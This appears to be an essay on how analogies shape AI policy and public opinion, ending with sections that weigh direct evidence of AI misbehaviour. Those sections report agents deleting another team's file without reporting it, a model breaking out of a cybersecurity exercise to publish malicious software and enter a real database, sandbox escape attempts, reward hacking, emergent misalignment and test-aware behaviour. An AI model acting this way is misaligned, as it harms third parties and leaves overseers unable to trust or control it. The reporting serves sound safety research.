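First, analogies can influence invention. After General Motors cancelled its electric car in the early 2000s, the phrase "computer on wheels" reportedly helped keep engineers and investors interested in electric vehicles. In the Soviet Union, official philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines. Researchers there came to treat computers as tools to think with, and the Academy of Sciences did not recognize "AI" as a label until 1987.

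Analogies also influence who studies a technology. Comparing AI to a brain suggests a role for neuroscientists, and comparing it to an agent with its own incentives suggests one for economists. Analogies can also affect whether governments take up an issue. Campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines drew attention to gruesome injuries and won international bans, but campaigners against "killer robots" have tried a similar approach with less success.

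When officials compare policies, their analogy for AI can make some options easier to see than others. Calling AI a product suggests product safety rules. Maas warns that such rules may miss risks that arise during development, before sale.

Maas's examples are mostly case histories, so it's hard to know how much the words mattered. The American military used to describe the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of war like land or sea. According to The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, Maas thinks this description helped justify the creation of US Cyber Command. But intruders got into the military's classified networks in 2008, which would have been a strong reason to create the command however the military described the internet.

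Analogies probably matter most in the last stage, when legislators and courts apply the law, because judges in many countries have to reason from earlier cases. An American law, Section 230, protects websites from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's developer might be able to claim some of that protection if the chatbot is like a search engine, but could be liable for its false statements about people if it is more like an author.

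In lawsuits over image generators, artists have called the models "collage tools" that store compressed copies of their pictures. Others have compared a model to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture but keeps no copy. Researchers have since got one of these models to reproduce a small number of its training pictures almost exactly, so neither comparison is quite right.

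## Whether analogies change public opinion about AI

People who publicly compare AI with a tiger cub or an atomic bomb usually hope to change their listeners' opinions. A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by describing the same facts differently. It is easy to see a framing effect where there is none, because people also choose words that fit their existing opinions. Someone who calls AI a thief probably distrusts it, but the distrust may have come first. Researchers can test whether a comparison changes opinions by randomly choosing who reads it. To learn whether the change lasts, they have to question the same people again weeks later.

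### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments of this kind are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, asked 485 students how an invented city should reduce its crime. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting it, but both groups saw the same crime figures. People who imagine a real beast loose in a city want to hunt it down, while those who imagine a real virus want to find its source and stop it spreading. The students seemed to reason about crime in the same way. Among those who read about a beast, 74% of proposals were for more police or harsher punishment, compared with 56% among those who read about a virus.

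The gap was almost as large when the two reports differed by a single word. It disappeared when people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word. In two more experiments, people chose which aspect of Addison to investigate. When the metaphor opened the report, 40% of the beast group chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22% of the virus group. The metaphor had no effect when it came in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor shapes how people interpret what they read next.

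Most readers probably noticed the metaphor but didn't think it had affected them. Only 3% of participants in the first experiment, and 7% in the second, named it as the part of the report that had influenced them most. In later experiments, about 65% could recall the word, and they were no more influenced by it than people who had forgotten it.

In 2013, Thibodeau and Boroditsky found a similar effect when people chose from a list of five remedies. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers repeated the test with more controls in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They added a version of the report that called crime a "problem". They also wrote versions without the report's other metaphors, such as the city's weakened "defense systems", which might have reinforced the metaphor for crime. In two of their four experiments, they asked people about the remedies both before and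 after they read the report.

The choice of "beast", "virus" or "problem" made no significant difference in any of the four experiments. People favoured enforcement more after reading about Addison, but the increase was about the same whichever word they had read. The first three experiments, with 253, 259 and 252 people, each had less than a 30% chance of detecting a small effect, but the fourth, with 1,026 people, had at least an 80% chance.

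In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that the meaning of one of the five remedies, neighbourhood watch programmes, had changed. Both teams had counted these programmes as enforcement. On a scale from 0 (social reform) to 100 (enforcement), people rated them 59 on average in 2011, but a new group rated them 37 in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore counted them as reform. They used this classification to analyse responses from 526 new participants and from the 350 people in the fourth experiment by Steen and colleagues who had read the original report with a metaphor. They also ran an experiment that offered only two remedies, street patrols and better education.

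| Experiment | People | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, several metaphors | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, one word | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| Steen and colleagues, 2014, fourth experiment | 1,026, of whom 329 read "problem" | 53% | 55% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, combined data, new counting | 876 | 34% | 30% |
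| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, two remedies | 521 | 61% | 53% |

The fourth row is weak evidence. If the metaphor made no difference, a gap of that size would still occur by chance about one time in six. The gap became statistically significant only in a model that also controlled for factors such as age, sex and party, and an algorithm had selected that model from many candidates. Changing how to count an answer after a prediction has failed is also risky, although the new ratings are a good reason to do it here.

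In the combined data, the groups differed most clearly on neighbourhood watch, which 32% of the virus group ranked first, compared with 20% of the beast group. The metaphor therefore probably affected which remedy people preferred. Whether this supports the original theory depends on whether those people thought of neighbourhood watch as policing or community work. The experiment with two remedies avoids this problem, and its result would occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

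Thibodeau and Boroditsky also objected that "problem" is not a neutral word, because people think it makes crime sound less serious than "beast" or "virus" does. This is a fair point about the control group, but it doesn't explain why Steen and colleagues found no difference between the beast and virus groups.

The two sides now disagree about a much smaller effect than the one first reported. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky wrote that a single metaphor could change opinions by more than the difference between Democrats and Republicans. In 2015 they estimated the metaphor's effect at 5 to 7 percentage points, while Republicans were 10 to 20 points more likely than other people to choose enforcement.

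### Metaphors in politics generally

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, so it depends less on the details of any one. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants. They included only studies that compared a version with a metaphor to a version without one, which excluded the original crime experiments.

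On average, metaphors shifted people's opinions by 0.11 standard deviations in the direction the metaphor suggested. If opinions follow a bell curve, a typical person who read the metaphor would end up at about the 54th percentile of those who didn't. The effect was larger on beliefs (0.29) than on attitudes (0.10), and metaphors had no significant effect on what people intended to do. The average effect was also larger in journal articles (0.13) than in dissertations, conference papers and book chapters (0.05). This difference could be due to chance, or journals may be more likely to publish positive results, in which case the true average is lower.

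Metaphorical words alone had an effect of only 0.04. The effect was 0.22 when a whole message followed the logic of a metaphor, even if it used no metaphorical words. A reporter who writes mainly about which candidate is ahead treats an election as a race, even without calling it one. Similarly, an article about whether the United States or China has the better AI models might affect readers more than the phrase "arms race" would. But that article would also give readers different facts than an article about safety would, so its effect wouldn't come from the comparison alone.

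Experiments may underestimate the effect of some metaphors because researchers tend to test mild ones. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, found that the metaphors scholars analyse in real political texts are typically more negative and extreme than the ones they test on participants. Real audiences also hear the same metaphor many times, while Brugman and colleagues counted only the first exposure.

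### Reminders of nuclear accidents

An analogy gives people more to reason about than a single word does, but it doesn't necessarily persuade them. In April 2011, a few weeks after the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, Greenpeace hung a banner in New York's Grand Central Station that read "Chernobyl. Fukushima. Indian Point?" Indian Point was a nuclear plant in the same state. In a paper named after the banner, Boscarino (2016) tested whether such comparisons persuade people, using a 2015 survey of 2,544 American adults. One group answered questions about nuclear power straight away. The others first heard about Fukushima, either alone or together with Chernobyl or Three Mile Island, the site of a 1979 accident in Pennsylvania.

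Overall, people who heard about the accidents were no more likely to call nuclear power unsafe or to oppose it. Republicans who heard about an accident viewed nuclear power more favorably than Republicans who didn't. Of those who heard about one, 75.1% called nuclear power safe and 49.1% strongly supported it, compared with 64.5% and 34.7% of those who didn't. Democrats and independents showed no significant change.

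Boscarino suggests that Republicans, who already favoured nuclear power more than others did, were defending their side. That is possible, but the survey also told the people who heard about accidents, and only them, that some consider nuclear power a reliable, domestic source of energy. Republicans may just have agreed with that. Boscarino also looked for effects by age and by distance from a nuclear plant, and examining more groups makes it more likely that one will show a difference by chance. People within 50 miles of a plant were less likely to want more nuclear power if they had heard about an accident (28.2% compared with 34.4%).

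Most of these people had probably already heard of Chernobyl, so they learned little from a reminder. Boscarino cites another experiment in which comparing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere to water in a bathtub did increase support for action. The water keeps rising as long as more flows in than drains out, so slowing the tap may not be enough to stop it. This comparison explained something that many people get wrong about climate change. An analogy about AI might likewise have more effect if it explained how training works than if it just mentioned something frightening.

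### The public's own metaphors

Surveys can show which comparisons people already use for AI. Between May 2023 and August 2024, with some gaps, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like" (*From tools to thieves*, 2025). They got 11,790 usable answers and sorted most of them into 20 groups, such as tool, friend, library, brain, god and thief.

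They then used language models to estimate what each answer implied about AI. To measure how human-like a metaphor made AI sound, they compared the probability a model assigned to "he" or "she" in the sentence with the probability it assigned to "it". "He is a teacher" is more natural than "It is a teacher", so comparing AI to a teacher counts as human-like. By this measure, people's metaphors became 34% more human-like over the period. They also became 41% warmer, meaning they made AI sound friendlier.

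People whose metaphors implied that AI was warm, competent or human-like tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it less. Together, the metaphors and these implied perceptions accounted for 21% of the variation in trust and 18% in willingness to use AI. That is quite a lot for one short answer, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

The data don't show that the metaphors caused the trust. An illustrator who thinks AI companies copied her work might call AI a thief for that reason, and she would presumably distrust it just as much if nobody had suggested the word. People may also have started to use friendlier metaphors because chatbots became more pleasant to talk to. Women were more likely than men to describe AI as human-like but trusted it less, which fits poorly with the idea that human-like metaphors simply produce trust.

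Cheng and colleagues introduce their survey by citing the crime experiments as evidence that metaphors can unconsciously change what people do. That claim goes beyond the evidence, because the experimenters asked people about policy and did not observe their behaviour. The survey is better evidence of people's opinions than of the reasons for them.

### Human-like language and warnings

In June 2026, researchers reported a randomized test of whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions about it. The 815 participants read about either large language models or recommendation systems, in passages that did or did not describe AI as if it had human abilities. The human-like descriptions made no substantial difference to their views. Other participants' views did change after they read a text about the dangers of AI. This shows that the questions could detect a change of opinion,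 which makes the lack of an effect from human-like descriptions more informative.

The warning contained claims about what AI might do, whereas the other passages differed mainly in style. This suggests that claims about AI affect readers more than word choice does, such as whether a model "understands" or "processes" a question. A comparison such as Hinton's tiger cub is vivid language that also implies a claim about danger, so it remains unclear whether it would affect readers more like the warning or more like a change in style. Human-like language might also gradually affect people who read it every day.

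FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a larger project, with 8,255 participants across interviews, group discussions and surveys. The researchers wanted people to understand that AI can reproduce social bias and to support rules against such bias. In interviews, they tried comparing AI to an amplifier, steroids, a telescope, a film plot, a credit score, a rigged game and a saw that cuts grooves. Only the amplifier went on to the first large survey, which also tested a new image of AI cutting data into shreds and taping them back together.

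In a pilot survey of 250 people, participants also understood AI better after reading a plain definition saying that it finds patterns in large amounts of data. After reading either of the two most effective definitions, people were less inclined to think of AI as sentient. One of those two added that AI does not have awareness or consciousness as humans do.

In the large surveys, FrameWorks compared people who read a message with people who read nothing. The amplifier message also explained that biased data leads to biased results, so readers who became more concerned might have been responding to that explanation rather than to the analogy. The fairest comparison would be with a message that gave the same explanation without the analogy. Some results may also be due to chance. The second survey tested 12 messages, and if each had been compared on five sets of questions, about three of the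 60 results would have looked significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

### Arguments for AI risk

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four informal polls with about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and gave a new estimate. In the first poll, where each argument came with counterarguments, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them, although many said they found the argument fairly compelling.

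When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly, by about 1.3% on average in the main poll of 500 people. 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them. If people were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so even the direction of the change is uncertain. AI Impacts ran the polls at different times and did not randomly assign people to see counterarguments, but the first poll was lopsided enough that the counterarguments probably mattered. The first poll may also be the more realistic test, because people usually hear both sides in public debate. For example, people who hear Hinton's tiger cub analogy may soon hear LeCun's jet engine analogy too.

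Participants weren't very good at judging what had persuaded them. One of the eleven arguments, a control, claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. Asking an audience whether an analogy was convincing may therefore reveal little about whether it changed any minds.

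The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people using catastrophic tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about dangerous new agents raised them less. One of these treated AI as a second intelligent species, much as Russell's gorilla comparison does. It is the closest thing in the polls to a test of an analogy about AI risk, but it can't isolate the effect of the comparison because nobody read the same argument without it.

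The appeal to expert opinion did worst. A reader suggested this was because it mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at about 5%, while the participants' own average was 24%. If so, participants may have lowered their estimates to match the experts'.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people to see which themes were most likely to get the public to act. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers want to mobilize the public for AI regulation, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work, but this also gave them an interest in finding effective ones.

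They explain the result by saying that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about things outside their own experience. The message test doesn't show that these are the reasons. People might believe a warning about extinction but not know what to do about it, whereas a parent can take a chatbot away from a child. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in various polls about 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. A message can therefore fail to make people act even if many of them already agree with it.

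They also think a familiar source can help or hurt an analogy. Films such as *The Terminator* make it easier to imagine losing control of AI, but may also make the danger seem like fiction. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, could affect its audience more because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of other cities. If this is right, comparing AI with nuclear weapons might make the dangers of AI feel more real, but the message test doesn't show whether it would.

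### What an experiment would have to test

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to read a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, aircraft or evolution, and then measured their views on AI. This is surprising, given how much people argue about whether such comparisons mislead the public. In the existing experiments, researchers either changed a few words, tested whole arguments, or studied another subject.

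One reason may be that a good experiment would need a lot of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly 16/d² people in each group. An effect of 0.22 would require about 330 people per group, and the average effect of 0.11 about 1,300. An effect of 0.04, the average for metaphorical words, would require 10,000. Researchers need fewer people if they measure opinions before and after, but the June 2026 experiment would still almost certainly have missed an effect of 0.04.

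The groups should also read the same facts. In a test of the aircraft comparison, everyone might read a proposal that regulators should check AI models before release. One group would also read that regulators already do this for airliners, and another would read an equally long explanation without the comparison. A third group might read the comparison followed by the objection that engineers know much more about why planes fail. Researchers could ask everyone again a month later to see whether any effect lasts, because the people who read about crime in Addison or the AI Impacts arguments answered within minutes.

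A small effect might grow if an analogy also influences what people read next. In the 2011 crime experiments, people who read a description of crime as a beast were more likely to choose to find out more about the police and prisons. Similarly, people who hear that AI is like the atomic bomb may become more convinced over time if they go on to read mostly about arms races. But they may also come across objections or forget the comparison.

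Studies can usefully measure what people infer from an analogy as well as whether it changes their support for regulation. Someone who reads that AI is like nuclear weapons might not become more worried but still wrongly conclude that inspectors could track a stolen model the way they track uranium. A survey that measured only worry would miss this mistake. Researchers could ask people which features of nuclear weapons they expect AI to share, and compare their answers with what is known about AI.

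## Whether direct evidence can replace analogies

People who compare AI with uranium may assume AI has properties that only uranium has. They would avoid that mistake if they argued from direct evidence about AI systems, as Matthew Barnett urged in his 2024 essay against most analogies about AI risk. Someone told that AI is like an alien visitor forms a picture of how it will behave, although the speaker has not explained why it would behave that way.

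Barnett allowed that an analogy can explain a new idea, convey a mental picture, or serve as one case in a reference class. Only the last use provides evidence, and he considered that evidence weak unless the speaker has looked for all the relevant cases. Ajeya Cotra, for example, had compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which might attack its keeper as an adult. Barnett asked why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever. He thought the chimpanzee example worked well to show that misalignment is possible, but was no better than the retriever for judging how likely it is. One reader answered that the retriever was the more selective choice, because people have domesticated only a tiny share of all species.

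### Challenging only the other side

Barnett also complained that people hold analogies to uneven standards. He said that those who fear AI are quick to explain why it isn't like a toaster or Google Maps, but are less strict about their own comparisons. He recalled that on LessWrong, comparing AI to domesticated animals drew far more objections than comparing it to aliens, even though nobody has ever observed aliens. He acknowledged that he was relying on memory. A reader replied that people use their limited time to rebut bad arguments for conclusions they think are wrong, so their silence about an argument doesn't mean they accept it.

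This explains the habit, but the habit can still mislead a group. Suppose its members hear 100 analogies for their view and 100 against it, and half of each are bad. They reject 80% of the bad ones they dislike, but only 20% of the bad ones they like. They are left with 90 analogies for their view, 40 of them bad, and 60 against it, 10 of them bad. Their view now seems to have 50% more arguments behind it than the opposing view. The same thing would happen in a group that dismisses AI risk. It could also happen with experiments, if people looked for flaws only in experiments whose results they disliked, so giving up analogies wouldn't solve the problem.

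### Arguing without comparisons

In the same essay, Barnett predicted that AI systems would be "born directly into our society" and fill "largely human-shaped holes" in it. A reader objected that this makes AI sound like a child, and that a hidden comparison is worse than an open one because people may take it for a technical argument. Barnett had also written that AIs would be everywhere and would befriend hundreds of millions of people, which the reader thought would sound alarming if the passage had begun with incomprehensible aliens. Barnett replied that he had meant the description to be evocative and had kept it separate from his argument, and he added a paragraph to clarify this. So he didn't contradict himself, but even he found it useful to describe future AI in terms of something familiar.

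Some readers thought people can't avoid using analogies. One cited Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who holds that people can't think without them. Another asked how anyone could reason without analogies about something that doesn't exist yet. If Hofstadter is right, people can't follow a rule against all analogies, but they can still reject bad ones.

A reader who shared Barnett's frustration suggested a more practical standard. They claimed they could restate every comparison in their own writing as an abstract description of the mechanism, for instance in pseudocode, an informal outline of a computer program. If an argument still holds when restated this way, the comparison was only an illustration. Hinton's warning about the tiger cub doesn't hold without a further claim about what gradient descent leaves in a network.

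Another reader, like a commenter in the biorisk dispute, objected to ranking sources as good or bad at all. Someone had recently compared language models to mattresses, and it would be silly to reply that nobody can sleep on a language model. Likewise, we can't say whether a chimpanzee or a retriever is the better comparison until we know what the speaker wants to show. But this doesn't answer Barnett's main demand, because anyone making a claim about AI still needs evidence that it is true of AI.

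### Narrow training with broad effects

The claim that training can produce behavior nobody intended is a good test of Barnett's proposal. People long supported the claim by analogy to human evolution, but researchers can now test it on language models.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without warning the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. They called this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as a class on computer security.

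Anthropic found something similar with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. A model that learned to do this in training also became misaligned in other ways. But IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* reports that the misalignment almost disappeared when the researchers told the model that reward hacking was acceptable.

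Both experiments support the claim without relying on the analogy to evolution. They also complicate the evolution argument, which depends on the assumption that training acts only on outward results. In each case, similar outward behaviour had very different effects depending on the context in which the model learned it. Developers can change that context, whereas natural selection offered no way to explain to our ancestors why a trait was favoured.

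Unintended effects may also be partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow training causes broad but uneven misalignment. They could use a model's internal activity before this training to partly predict how well it would do on particular questions afterward. None of this research shows how often ordinary training has such effects, because the researchers deliberately chose data that might cause them.

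### Cheating rates

Surveys of released models come closer to answering that. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

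OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Chance can't explain a gap that large, but it could explain smaller ones. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Rates also vary widely among models from the same company, since another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in only 8.0% of runs.

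Human evolution is a single case, so it could never have shown this variation. If training produces unintended conduct in one model nearly 80 times as often as in another, it makes little sense to ask how often training goes wrong in general. It would be more useful to find out what the developers of the better models did differently, but the tracker doesn't show that. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. The UK's AI Security Institute has no such customers, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of its capability evaluations.

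### Rerunning an incident

The most detailed evidence comes from cases where Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, September 2026). The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation.

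Anthropic's researchers tested that explanation by returning to particular moments in the record, changing one thing, and running the model again. Nobody can test a theory about human evolution this way.

- They showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly recognized evidence as real in about 1% of its steps.
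- They added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan. It then said that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of them, much as before.
- They reminded the model to stay within the exercise. It stopped immediately in 90% of runs if the reminder came last, but in only 40% if the reminder came three steps earlier.

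The model always abandoned its original route when it received an explicit message that it had reached the public internet, although in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, but found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal evidence. The incident therefore supports the claim that training can produce unintended behavior, but not the stronger claim that trained systems acquire hidden goals.

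The researchers also looked for causes in training. They gave a partly trained version of Mythos 5 more tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, this version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, and the finished Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. In a separate simulation of an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, eight ordinary Claude models never carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. Developers can act on results like these, whereas the analogy with evolution doesn't show them which training tasks to change.

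### Which runs to count

Even a directly measured failure rate for AI depends on the test. Anthropic built simulated tasks that a model couldn't complete without breaking the rules. Some were hacking exercises, and others were coding tasks in a sandbox, a closed environment the model was supposed to stay inside.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
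| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Claude Mythos 5.1 was the best of these models in the sandbox but fourth best in the hacking exercise. Anthropic warns that all the rates are probably too high, because an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour.

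The measured rate of real incidents depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only the four incidents it already knew about. These involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million. But most of those transcripts came from tasks that gave the model little reason or opportunity to attack anyone. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the model might have had internet access. It found six of the seven runs, or about one in 23,500.

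One could defend 82%, one in 23,500 or one in 69 million as the rate at which Claude models do serious harm. Choosing among them means choosing a reference class, as it does with hand-reared animals, but researchers can at least run more tests on AI models in the conditions that matter. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. A list of known incidents can't provide a rate, though, because nobody knows how many runs were uneventful.

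### Today's models as a source

All of this evidence comes from existing systems, but much of the debate is about future ones. Using today's models to predict how a superintelligence would behave is itself an argument by analogy. Like any other, it holds only if whatever causes the behavior in today's models also operates in the later ones.

Today's models are much better evidence about future AI than tigers are, because developers will probably train the next models in similar ways and can run experiments to study what causes the models' behavior. But one of Barnett's readers warned that the comparisons that seem most natural are also the most likely to make people overconfident. People can easily assume that the next model will behave like the last one, while few expect an AI to behave exactly like a tiger.

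One inference of this kind, from how agents behave alone to how they behave in a team, has already failed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company that tested agents one at a time and then deployed them as a team could badly underestimate how much they would cheat.

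#### Greater ability

In the AI Security Institute's tests, a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its ability, and researchers attributed the cheating to training methods, according to CyberScoop. The harm depends both on how often a model cheats and on what people let it do. If a new model cheats half as often as the old one but people give it ten times as many tasks, the number of cheats rises fivefold, and each may do more damage if the tasks are more important.

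In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) quotes the view that a model that cheats when little is at stake will also cause trouble when more is. That is plausible, but it is still an inference from one setting to another. A model might be more careful when the stakes are higher, as many people are, or it might have more to gain from cheating. Researchers can test this for moderate stakes, but they can't safely give a model a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe.

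Greater ability could also make some kinds of failure possible for the first time. A model that can't copy itself to other computers won't do so, whatever its inclinations, so its clean record is little evidence of how a model that can would behave. Anthropic adds that future models may eventually act in ways too sophisticated for its tests to simulate realistically.

#### Awareness of being tested

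Models, like people, may behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. In August 2026, OpenAI described what it calls reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and adjusts its behaviour to match. OpenAI compares this to an image classifier that seemed to recognize a disease in X-rays but had learned to recognize which hospital took them. The classifier's answers were right as long as the hospital was correlated with the disease. Similarly, a reward-seeking model would behave well as long as it expected the grader to reward good behaviour.

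This makes a low cheating rate hard to interpret. We can't tell from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% rate alone whether it is the most honest of the 20 models in Gray Swan's tracker or whether it recognized some of the scenarios as tests.

Test awareness can make a model look safer than it is, but it can also make a model look more dangerous. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, models took severely harmful actions only when they treated something about the situation as fake in their reasoning. They were right that it was fake, and they might have behaved better if they had thought real people would suffer. Anthropic calls such tests "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

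Experience outside tests helps correct for this. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe, it agreed, but said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. But this evidence isn't available before a release, and it covers only the opportunities to cause harm that users have given the model so far.

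#### Checking the predictions

Forecasts from one model to the next have an advantage over the other analogies in the debate, because people can soon check them. Anthropic's audits before it released Mythos 5 did not reveal how severe the model's misalignment was. Someone who then expected its successor to be just as bad would have been wrong too, since Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions less than half as often in the same exercise. If developers published such forecasts before testing each new model, others could learn how far results carry over and which changes in training make the forecasts unreliable.

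A good record of such forecasts would justify more confidence about the next similar model. It would justify much less confidence about the first model that people couldn't correct or switch off, because people would have been able to correct or switch off every model in the record.
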